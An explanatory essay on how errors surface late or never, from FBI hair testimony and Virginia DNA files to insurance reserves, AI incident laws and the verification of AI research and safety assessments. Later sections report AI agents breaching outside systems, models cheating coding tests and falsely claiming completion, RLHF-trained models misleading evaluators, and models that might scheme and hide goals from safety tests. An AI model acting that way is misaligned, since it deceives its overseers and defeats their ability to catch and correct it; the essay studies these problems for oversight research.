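For decades, FBI examiners compared hairs from crime scenes with suspects' hairs under a microscope and told juries what they had found. They had no reliable way to check whether two similar hairs came from the same person. An examiner could learn that the jury had convicted the defendant, but the examiner's own testimony might have contributed to that verdict. Like the doctor who infected his patients with typhoid, examiners could see their judgement confirmed by results it had helped to cause.

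DNA testing supplied the missing check, and by 2000 the FBI routinely tested mitochondrial DNA from hair. In 2002 the FBI scientists Max Houck and Bruce Budowle published a study comparing examiners' findings with DNA results for the same hairs. In 80 cases the examiner had found that a hair was consistent with a particular person's, and in nine of them (11%) DNA showed that it came from someone else. People related through their mothers usually have the same mitochondrial DNA, so the test can rule a person out but cannot prove a match, and the true share of errors could be higher.

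The Justice Department did not begin a broad review of old cases until 2012, after DNA testing had exonerated several people convicted partly on hair evidence. The department identified nearly 3,000 cases to examine. Reviewers read the transcripts of trials in which an examiner had testified. When the defendant had pleaded guilty, there was no testimony, so they could check only the original laboratory report.

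The reviewers looked for three kinds of overstatement by FBI hair examiners. Wisconsin Watch's *Here's how the FBI got it wrong* (2017) explains that some examiners stated or implied that a hair could have come from only one person, which a microscope cannot show. Others put a probability on the match, which nobody had the data to calculate because there was no national collection of hair to show how common a given type was. Others cited the number of hairs they had compared during their careers as evidence that they were right. That number reflected their practice, but without feedback it couldn't show how often they had been correct.

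By April 2015 the FBI had reviewed about 500 cases involving microscopic hair analysis. In 268 of them, an examiner had testified against the defendant at trial, and the Innocence Project's *FBI Agents Gave Erroneous Testimony* reports that 257 of these (96%) contained erroneous statements. At least 35 of the defendants had been sentenced to death, and reviewers found errors in 33 of their cases. Nine of these defendants had already been executed. The Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015) reports that 26 of the 28 examiners had made erroneous statements in testimony or written reports.

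The reviewers arrived at the 96% figure by comparing what examiners had said with what the science could support, so it doesn't measure how many hairs came from someone else or how many defendants were innocent. An examiner could exaggerate the evidence about a hair that was the defendant's. The Equal Justice Initiative's *FBI Admits Flawed Forensic Testimony Affected at Least 32 Death Penalty Cases* (2015) emphasises that the errors mostly favoured the prosecution. This is unsurprising, because the FBI was counting trials in which hair evidence had helped the prosecution.

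These errors could have been found without DNA. The transcripts existed from the start, and a statistician could have objected to an invented probability on the day of the trial. DNA testing gave officials a reason to reread the transcripts by showing that some prisoners were innocent. Hiding hairs of known origin among the real casework could also have exposed false matches much earlier.

The delay allowed the mistakes to spread. FBI examiners had trained 500 to 1,000 state and local analysts in the same methods. A defendant who asked one of these analysts for a second opinion might have heard the same exaggeration, because both experts had learned it from the same source.

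The Justice Department and the FBI promised to notify the affected defendants. In federal cases, the department also agreed not to argue that it was too late to challenge the conviction, and the FBI offered new DNA tests where a court or prosecutor asked for them. The department later issued standard wording for hair examiners and barred them from claiming that a hair could have come from only one person or from citing the number of examinations they have performed as a measure of their accuracy. The FBI still considers microscopic comparison valid but now uses it together with DNA testing.

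### Evidence taped to a worksheet

A new test can reveal an old error only if the evidence still exists. In 1982 a Virginia jury convicted Marvin Anderson, an 18-year-old volunteer firefighter, of rape, and he was sentenced to 210 years. The state laboratory could not yet test DNA. The Los Angeles Times' *She Taped Their Innocence Inside Her Crime Lab Files* reports that the laboratory's standard procedure was to return biological evidence to the authorities, who destroyed it after a few years except in death penalty cases. But Mary Jane Burton, who worked at the laboratory, kept samples in her files, and nobody knows for certain why.

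In 2001 the laboratory's director opened Anderson's file and found pieces of swab attached to a worksheet. DNA tests excluded Anderson, and the governor pardoned him in 2002. Tests on samples from old files then cleared two more men, Julius Ruffin and Arthur Whitfield. Two victims had wrongly identified Whitfield as their attacker.

The laboratory discovered that some of its scientists had routinely kept such samples between 1973 and 1988. In 2004 the governor ordered a search of a random tenth of the files for evidence from sex offences. This led to tests in 31 cases, which exonerated three more men. The following year, he ordered a search of all the remaining files for felonies against people. The Virginia State Crime Commission's *Virginia Post-Conviction DNA Testing Program and Notification Project* (2019) gives the results:

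| Stage of the search | Number |
|---|---|
| Case files from 1973 to 1988 | About 534,000 |
| Files with biological evidence that seemed testable | 3,051 |
| Those that also named a suspect | 2,204 |
| Cases with a conviction and a completed DNA test | 860, involving 969 people |
| People exonerated through the project | 13 |

Fewer than 1% of the files contained anything to test. Many of the others concerned crimes without biological evidence. But in cases where the laboratory had returned such evidence and the authorities had destroyed it, later advances in DNA testing could not help.

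The tests did not give all 969 people an answer. The Death Penalty Information Center's *What Percent of Convictions Are Mistaken* (2012) reports that in two-thirds of the cases the tests could not determine whether the DNA came from the convicted person. The 13 exonerations are therefore a minimum. Researchers who analysed the results estimated that 8 to 15% of convictions for sexual assault were potentially wrongful, depending on how they counted.

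Scientists had kept the samples in these cases long before anyone questioned the convictions, so the search for errors, unlike most, didn't depend on which prisoners had good lawyers or strong claims of innocence. The National Institute of Justice cautions that the search still covered only one state, one 15-year period and cases with surviving evidence.

More work remained after the laboratory found an error. It sent the results to the police and prosecutors, but the state also had to trace the convicted people, some of whom had died or could not be found. Federal funding restrictions had initially limited the tests to violent felonies. At the end of the project, staff reviewed the suspects they had excluded for this reason and found another 289 people who had been entitled to be told that evidence from their cases still existed. They sent the last letters in January 2020, more than 15 years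 after the first random search.

People who sign off on work usually cannot tell which records will matter later. A laboratory that kept evidence only from doubtful cases would have thrown away the evidence in Whitfield's case, because two victims had identified him. For AI-assisted work, the equivalent of the swab might be the exact output, the model version and the material the reviewer saw. If a company deletes these after a month, an investigator who has a better test two years later may have nothing to test.

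### Deadlines for discovering a mistake

Courts also have to decide how long after a mistake it can still be corrected. A statute of limitations gives an injured person a fixed time to sue. If that time always started on the day of the mistake, it could run out before the person knew about the injury. Many legal systems therefore apply a discovery rule, under which the time starts when the person knew, or reasonably should have known, about the injury and its cause. In 1949 the US Supreme Court allowed a railway worker to sue over a lung disease he developed after decades of breathing dust, because he could not have been expected to know about it earlier.

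A statute of repose sets a final deadline for suing that applies even if nobody has discovered the mistake. Suppose patients have two years from discovery to sue, but never more than four years from the mistake, and a pathologist misreads a slide in January 2020. If the patient finds out in March 2021, she has until March 2023 to sue. If she finds out in March 2025, she can't sue, because her right to do so expired 14 months earlier, in January 2024.

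There are good reasons for such a limit. After 20 years, witnesses may have died and the defendant may have lost the records that would show the decision was reasonable. Insurers also need to know when they can stop setting money aside. But the limit removes the threat of liability for the errors that take longest to discover. If errors surfaced evenly over ten years, a four-year limit would rule out claims for 60% of them.

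The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which explicitly covers software and AI systems, combines both rules. People have three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Their right to sue normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury took a long time to appear. The directive is due to apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

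### Reserving money for errors nobody has reported

Insurers know that this year's mistakes will lead to claims in later years. They set aside money for losses that are "incurred but not reported", meaning the harmful event has happened but the claim has not arrived.

In an invented example, an insurer covers firms that check building plans. In the past, 20% of the claims from a given year's work arrived within 12 months and the rest over the next three years. For its latest year, the insurer has received 10 claims in the first 12 months. If these are 20% of the eventual total, it should expect 10 / 0.2 = 50 claims, of which 40 have yet to arrive. If claims average $50,000 each, it needs a reserve of $2 million for those 40.

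The estimate is right only if errors still come to light as quickly as they used to. If the firms have started using AI and its mistakes are harder to spot, perhaps only 10% of claims arrive in the first year. The true total is then 100, and 90 are still to come. The insurer has set aside enough for only 40 of those, so it is $2.5 million short.

If no claims have arrived, the same calculation gives 0 / 0.2 = 0, suggesting that the insurer needs no reserve. Actuaries can avoid this by starting from an outside estimate of the total. If similar work normally leads to 50 claims, and 80% of them take more than a year to arrive, the insurer reserves for 40 after the first year even if none have arrived. This method, which Ronald Bornhuetter and Ronald Ferguson published in 1972, keeps the insurer from treating a lack of claims as proof of safety. But the reserve is only as good as the outside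 estimate, and for a new kind of AI work there may be no similar work to base that estimate on.

Many professional liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, which spares the insurer some of this uncertainty. The insurer can then raise its price when late claims start to appear. The professional takes on the risk of late discovery and may have to buy extra cover when they retire.

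Reserves also cover only errors that eventually lead to claims, so insurance can price errors that are discovered late but not those that are never discovered. If 1,000 building plans contain a serious flaw and 50 of them lead to claims, the insurer has to pay for those 50 and has no financial reason to charge for the other 950, even if they leave people living in less safe buildings.

### Duties to report AI incidents

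Several governments now require AI companies to report serious incidents. The reporting period can be short, but it starts only when the company learns of an incident.

| Rule | Deadline for reporting | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days after becoming aware, 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
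| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to someone's health, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report once it has established that its system caused the incident or probably did. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties, so Article 73 will have little to apply to until the end of 2027. Under Article 55, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must already report serious incidents without undue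 delay.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and substantially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Members of the public can report incidents too, so the state may learn of some that a developer has missed or not disclosed.

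None of these rules would normally cover an ordinary false approval. If an analyst approves an AI-written report with a subtle mistake, and a city builds a road in the wrong place because of it, the harm may not be serious enough to fall under them. Even if it were, somebody would have to notice the mistake and connect it to the AI system.

A low number of reports can mean few incidents or poor monitoring. A developer that rarely looks for incidents may report none and still comply with the law.

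### How long discovery took in 2026

In 2026, AI agents reached computer systems outside their developers' control several times. The dates come from company statements and press reports, including OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), Anadolu Agency's account of Anthropic's disclosure (July 2026) and the Press Trust of India's report on OpenAI's September pause (September 2026).

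| Incident | Event | Developer's discovery | Disclosure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | By 31 August, a halt to external cyber evaluations |
| OpenAI gains access to an Australian Medicare portal | June | August | September, to the government | – |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face | Containment from 20 July, and a two-week pause in some training announced on 18 August |
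| An OpenAI agent gets around internet restrictions during training | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September | An end to that training run and a wider pause |

In the Hugging Face case, the victim announced the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. In the Australian case, OpenAI did not learn what had happened for at least a month. It is doubtful whether any of the three laws would have applied to that incident, but a deadline counted from discovery would have started only in August.

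These delays cannot show how long discovery usually takes, because an incident from June that takes a year to find would not be in the table yet. Insurers adjust for such missing cases using how late claims came in for earlier years, but AI agents of this kind are too new to have that history.

Break-ins are also easier to discover than many other AI errors, because they leave records on somebody else's computer and the owner has a reason to check those records. If an AI system gives a company a plausible but mistaken analysis, there may be no unusual activity to record and no outsider with a reason to investigate.

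## Which AI outputs may never be checked against an outcome?

People can check many AI outputs within minutes, but a mistaken analysis may go unnoticed for years. Sometimes the truth is late, and people only have to wait for it. Sometimes it is costly, because someone has to pay for an experiment or an expert's time. It can also be unobtainable, when no feasible check would settle the question.

### Work that people can check but could not have done

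People can sometimes check a result that no human could have produced. For example, nobody has managed to factor a 600-digit number chosen to be hard to factor, but if an AI system found its two prime factors, anyone with a laptop could confirm the answer almost instantly by multiplying them. A forecast of tomorrow's rain is equally easy to check, however complicated the method behind it.

Research mathematics has examples too. An OpenAI model disproved a long-standing belief about how to arrange points so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

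People can check code that they could not have written if they have adequate tests. A railway manager who couldn't write a timetabling program can still test whether its timetables ever put two trains on the same track at once. But her tests cover only the faults she thought of, and some faults are much harder to find. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) warn in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that flaws in AI-written research code can pass into the models that developers train with it. Such a flaw may be undetectable, and removing it means retraining the model.

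People know how to do many tasks whose results they may never be able to check. For example, any experienced manager could write a memo recommending that a company close one of its offices, but the company may never find out whether this was good advice.

Bowkis and colleagues use a related distinction from the AI researcher Jan Leike, between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answers. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree, for example about what a research paper implies. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even if they can't say exactly how. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement of the output is systematically flawed.

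The answer to a crisp task can still arrive late. The question of how many people will live in Kenya in 2050 has one right answer, but nobody can look it up yet. A task that looks crisp may also contain fuzzy decisions. An AI agent that tests another model for dangerous behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it finds.

### The outcome lies years away

Suppose a city asks an AI system for a 20-year water plan. The system recommends a new reservoir because it forecasts that demand will grow by 1% a year, or about 22% in total. If the council approves the plan in 2027, the city will find out around 2047 whether it needed the reservoir. By then the council will have different members, and the AI model will be out of use.

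The council can learn something sooner if the plan includes predictions for earlier dates. If demand grows by 1% a year, as the plan assumes, it should be 5.1% higher after five years. If it has risen by only 2.5% by then, the plan probably overestimates growth, although a few wet summers could also explain the difference. This tests only one of the plan's assumptions, but it might be enough to stop the council from building too large a reservoir.

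An outcome that takes years to observe can also become impossible to observe. If a new council cancels the reservoir in 2032 and repairs leaking pipes instead, nobody will find out how the original plan would have worked.

### The decision removes its own comparison

Waiting does not reveal how an option nobody took would have turned out. Suppose a company asks an AI system whether to repair its old accounting software or replace it. The AI recommends repair, the company spends $2 million, and the software works. A replacement might have cost $1 million or $5 million. The company could ask suppliers what they would have charged, but their quotes wouldn't show what would have gone wrong during the replacement.

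An AI system's advice to settle a lawsuit may never be checked against an outcome. If the client accepts $300,000, no court will decide what the case was worth.

For a single decision like this, no one can find out which option would have been better. If an organisation makes the same kind of decision many times, it can run an experiment to find out which option is better on average. A chain with 200 shops could repair the software in 100 of them, chosen at random, and replace it in the rest. If it follows the AI's advice in all 200 shops at once, it can't compare the two options.

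### Many causes mix

Business advice often has a prompt and precise outcome that is weak evidence of whether the advice was good. Suppose a shop raises its prices because an AI system recommends it, and profits fall by 4% over the next year. The price rise may have driven customers away, or it may have kept profits from falling further after a competitor opened across the street.

A large enough experiment can separate the effect of the advice from other influences. Suppose the advice raises a shop's profits by 2 percentage points, while other influences typically move them up or down by about 10 points a year (the standard deviation). To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, researchers would need to randomly assign about 400 shops to follow the advice and 400 not to. If the advice adds only 1 point, they would need about 1,600 in each group.

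Few shopkeepers could run such an experiment, but the company that sells the AI system might have thousands of customers who would take part. The company could then pay to find out whether the advice works on average, which none of those customers could discover alone.

Legal advice is hard to judge by its outcome, because a client who loses in court may have had bad advice, a weak case or an unsympathetic judge. Some parts of the advice are easy to check, such as whether the court rulings it cites exist, but real citations are little evidence that the strategy was sound.

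### A new field has no similar cases

People often judge an unfamiliar piece of work by how similar work has turned out. For example, a bank can look up how often borrowers repaid a certain kind of loan. Statisticians call a group of similar past cases a reference class, and a new research field doesn't have one.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a way to get an informed verdict on such work. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data a model receives have changed in character. Kirgis and colleagues gave each question to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for use of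 the model and extra computing power for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

The authors gave the agents' work grades of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, including large literature reviews and hundreds of experiments, but they did badly at deciding what evidence would answer the question. They tested their ideas on small or hand-picked datasets and gave up on the most ambitious ideas within hours. After several failed attempts to build a detector, one agent argued that a detector of that kind was impossible. The reviewer called this a huge leap and compared it to proving a general claim with a few examples.

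If someone had published that conclusion, other researchers might have stopped trying to build such a detector, and then nobody would have discovered the mistake. The reviewer recognised the mistake because he had spent months on the same question. An agent working on a question no one has studied before will have no such reviewer.

The agents also used AI reviewers. One read only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts. But, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, both papers were bad, so this reviewer may reject every paper it reads. They would need to test it on good papers too to find out whether it can tell good research from bad.

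The human grades aren't ground truth either. The authors who graded the papers knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. The study covered only two questions, and some of its lead researchers were already known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The researchers repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, and plan to test newer models.

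Ordinary peer review is not a much better standard. Kirgis and colleagues cite tests in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the review.

Finding out whether research in a new field is right is usually slow and expensive. Other researchers may repeat the experiments, or try to build on them and fail, and after some years the field has its own track record. This happens sooner if someone pays for replications, and may never happen if everyone loses interest in the question.

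### Nobody can judge the result

Mathematics ought to be the easiest subject to check, because a proof is either valid or not. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of problems, most of them written by an unreleased model. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

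OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* adds that OpenAI revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

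Together these make up 2.4% of the manuscripts, but this isn't an estimate of the error rate, because some of the revisions may have been minor and nobody has properly checked most of the other papers. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the results that have no Lean proof.

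Experts find some of the manuscripts very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Other mathematicians were more positive, and one told reporters that the papers he had looked at cited other people's work better than before.

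Even if all the papers were clear, a single mathematician spending a week on each would need about eight years to check 400 of them. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human reviewers long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. If so, finding the truth takes a lot of work, and more reviewers or more Lean proofs would help. Reviewers will probably start with the famous problems, so an error in an obscure paper could survive because nobody reads the paper.

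An earlier test showed how much expert work checking AI proofs takes. In February 2026, mathematicians ran a challenge called First Proof, which asked AI systems to solve ten research problems that the mathematicians had already solved themselves. The Sociable reports that publicly available AI systems confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two were correct. OpenAI also tried the problems with an unreleased model. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, experts thought at least five of its proofs were likely correct, but they rejected one that OpenAI had been confident about.

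The organisers already had solutions, but they couldn't use them to determine whether a different proof was valid, because an argument can be wrong even if its conclusion is true. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, says some of the mistakes were ones no human who understood the words would make. That makes them harder to find for a reviewer who looks for the errors people usually make.

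Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't confirm the written argument published with it. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about equations for moving fluids, with a proof in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study in which Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and colleagues found that the Lean code does not match the written paper. Hansen still believes the code contains a real solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

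A proof also doesn't show that a result is new. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found solutions in the existing literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, corrected the claim right away, explaining that "open" there only meant that he didn't know of a solution.

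Secrecy can also prevent outsiders from checking a result that experts might otherwise understand. In late October 2026, OpenAI said that its model had proved part of another famous problem, the existence of the Yang–Mills theory used in physics. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI is keeping it private while a committee of five physicists examines it. OpenAI also says that a single AI agent produced nearly all of the 722 papers, each from one prompt. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises people to treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. OpenAI could let outsiders check both claims by releasing the proof and the model.

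People would have no way to find out whether an argument was correct if it used ideas that no human could follow and nobody could translate it into a form that a computer can check. Bowkis and colleagues think this could happen in research on how to control AI systems far more capable than people.

### The first clear failure would be a disaster

Some researchers hope that AI agents will do more and more AI safety work. Each generation would help people judge whether the next one is safe to use. Bowkis and colleagues call the final product of this work an overall safety assessment. It gives the probability that the next model is not scheming (strategically pursuing a hidden goal).

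The most direct test would be to put the model in a position to do serious harm and see what it does, but nobody can do this safely. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and measurements of what happens inside the model. They then have to judge what these results imply about a model with real power. Bowkis and colleagues consider this judgement fuzzy and hard to supervise.

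Combining the evidence is also hard. Suppose researchers think there is a 20% chance that the next model is scheming. They then get ten reassuring studies, each twice as likely to produce its result if the model is not scheming as if it is. If the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.02%. But if all ten rest on the same untested assumption about how such models behave, together they may be worth little more than one study, which would leave the chance at about 11%. Treating them as independent would then understate the chance of scheming by a factor of more than 400, even if each study were sound by itself.

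Using a model might not reveal a mistake in its safety assessment. Open sabotage would show that the assessment was too optimistic, but a model that behaves well for a year may be safe or may be waiting for a better opportunity for sabotage.

It is uncertain how often a serious failure would come without warning. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 revealed dangerous behaviour without causing a catastrophe, so developers can learn from at least some failures. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models' written reasoning may reveal their intentions, or their deception may be obvious. But they doubt that methods tested on these models will still work once models surpass people, so they argue that developers can't rely on trial and error. Their argument is much weaker if more capable models also fail in small, visible ways before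 they fail seriously.

No safe test can currently reveal the truth about a model that can hide its goals. Researchers could learn the truth, though with difficulty, if they could reliably read a model's goals from its internal workings or predict its behaviour from tests on weaker models. But to trust either method, they would have to know that it works on the stronger model, and they can't test that directly either.

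### Ten kinds of output compared

The delays and discovery probabilities in this table are the author's judgement, and no study has measured them. The discovery probability is the chance that a serious error is found within five years. "High" means above 80%, "medium" 20 to 80%, and "low" below 20%. Better figures may become available if AI companies adopt a proposal by Chan and colleagues, described by Bodkin and colleagues, to track how common known defects are and how long they take to find.

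| AI output | Usual delay before an error comes to light | Discovery probability | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of tomorrow's rain | One day | High | None |
| Code, for faults that the tests cover | Minutes | High | Somebody has to write good tests |
| Proof in Lean | Minutes for an invalid step, weeks or months for a mismatch with the written paper | High | Somebody has to compare the code with the paper |
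| Proof in ordinary prose | Days to years | High for famous problems, low for obscure ones | Expert time |
| Code, for security flaws | Months to years | Medium | Somebody has to look for them |
| Research in a new field | Years | Low to medium | Few people can judge it, and few repeat it |
| Business advice to one company | Months, but the result is ambiguous | Low | Other causes affect the result |
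| Advice to settle a lawsuit | No outcome arrives | Low | There is no verdict to compare with |
| A 20-year plan | Decades | Low | The wait, and changes to the plan |
| Assessment that the next AI model is not scheming | Unknown | Low if the model hides its goals | No safe direct test |

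## Does missing feedback do more damage in AI oversight than in professional review?

Missing feedback probably does more damage in AI oversight than in professional review when nobody can undo a wrong approval, such as a decision to use a dangerous model. For AI work that people can re-run and test, it may do less damage than in medicine or the courts. Researchers disagree mainly about how much AI safety work people can check this way.

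Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in detail that missing feedback does more damage in AI oversight. They consider AI agents that do research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. They assume the agents are not trying to sabotage the research, but still expect reviewers to find the agents' mistakes harder to spot than human ones. They also doubt that later events would expose those mistakes in time.

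### Training on approval

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then train the first to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. This rewards outputs that people approve of, whether or not they are correct. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the errors left after this training will mostly be ones that people tend to miss.

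In an invented example, a model makes 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, and training then removes the same percentage of each.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 100 | 10 |
| Subtle errors | 100 | 90 |
| Errors reviewers catch | 100 | 18 |
| Errors reviewers miss | 100 | 82 |

The reviewers see 82% fewer errors, but the number they miss has fallen by only 18%. The model has improved, but they will probably overestimate by how much. Training on approval makes matters worse only if it also turns errors that reviewers would have caught into errors they miss.

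Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that this can happen in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two small language models, one for reading and one for programming. The reading model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program the other model wrote, and could run their own tests.

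| Task and source of the training signal | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general ratings of chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators' false approvals of wrong outputs rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming, which the paper's summary reports as percentages. The relative increase was about 60% in both cases, while the models hardly became more accurate. After one version of the training, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the reading answers, which is worse than chance.

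The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs as on the earlier ones, so they had not become careless. But the reading model now argued more consistently for wrong answers and fabricated more convincing evidence. One faulty program passed all four tests an evaluator wrote for it but only 27% of the official tests.

Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding them only for correct answers or programs. Those models misled evaluators much less, so the harm seems to come from rewarding approval instead of correctness. Developers can avoid much of it where they have reliable answers to train on.

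The experiment is two years old, and its models were small even then. The programming result comes from ten evaluators. The researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests available rather than for human ratings, because their evaluators also tended to rely on simple tests. People with more time might have caught more errors, but the reviewer in the earlier examples, who signs off 200 outputs a day, has only 2.4 minutes for each in an eight-hour day.

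In some professions, as in AI oversight, those under review can adapt to what reviewers miss. A dishonest supplier can learn which claims Medicare pays without question, whereas tumours don't change in response to what radiologists overlook. Evidence from claims audits may therefore be more relevant to AI oversight than evidence from breast screening.

Employees can also learn to hide problems. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gives an example in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). A software executive offers developers a bonus for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard, and they earn it by making the program fail silently. Customers have as much trouble as before, but the executive can no longer see it. Wentworth thinks RLHF hides problems from AI developers in the same way, and he therefore considers it uniquely bad among alignment methods.

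He also considers the objection that organisations reward people for hiding problems all the time and humanity has survived. He answers that 20th-century technology made it hard to kill everyone. In effect, he accepts that hidden errors are an old problem and that AI is different mainly because a hidden error could do so much more harm.

### Unfamiliar, shared and numerous errors

Reviewers know what mistakes to expect from people, but AI agents can make different ones. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py". The model being tested could read the file name and behave well because of it. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not look for it. But once reviewers know about it, they can easily search every file for similar names.

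It is uncertain how much harder AI errors are to spot overall. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures for two models given impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. But testers caught these cases, so the figures can't show how many errors reviewers miss.

Correlated errors are another concern, because agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Studies that share an assumption can also fail together. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every study that assumed models couldn't do this would become unreliable. Human institutions can have this problem too. The FBI's hair examiners and the analysts they trained made the same mistakes.

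But correlated errors can be easier to discover. Suppose an AI system makes the same mistake in 1,000 contracts, and each contract has a 0.3% chance of exposing it. If those chances are independent, there is a 95% chance that at least one will expose it. A company that has kept its records can then find and correct the other contracts. If 1,000 lawyers each make a different mistake, with the same chance of discovery, only about three mistakes are discovered and the rest remain.

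This advantage disappears if whatever hides the mistake in one contract hides it in all of them. The advantage also doesn't help if people combine all the work into one decision before anyone discovers the mistake, as they would in a safety assessment based on hundreds of AI-written studies.

AI agents can also produce research faster than people can read it. Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to come under pressure to hurry. An agent could pick the most important studies for reviewers to read, but the reviewers would have to trust its choice. Agents may also start to design the measures that other agents try to score better on, and a flaw in one measure would affect all the research that uses it.

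An AI developer has some choice over how much its reviewers must check, though. Unlike a screening programme, which has to read the scan of every woman who comes, it can limit the research it accepts to what its reviewers can handle. It would then lose some of the speed that made the agents attractive, and might fall behind a competitor that set no such limit.

Reviewers may also be unable to follow the reasoning. Wentworth describes a medieval lord who watches an enemy mix dung, coal and brimstone. One adviser warns that the powder will explode, another calls it part of a magic ceremony, and the lord doesn't know enough to tell who is right. Patients are often in this position with surgeons, but they can ask another surgeon. If an AI system's research went beyond what any human could understand, the only second opinion would come from another AI system.

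### When correction comes too late

All these problems make a false approval less likely to be discovered. They would make AI oversight worse than professional review, but reviewers could still learn from the errors that were discovered.

Science has often recovered from poor judgement in this way. In the 19th century, physicists widely believed light travelled through a substance called the aether. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. Correction has worked less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research cannot rely on correction at all, because people might discover that a safety assessment was wrong only after they had started using a dangerous model.

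In *low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, describes when later correction is good enough. A situation is low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters little. People then care only about the system's average performance over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. The system will make mistakes, but people can correct it before anything irreversible happens.

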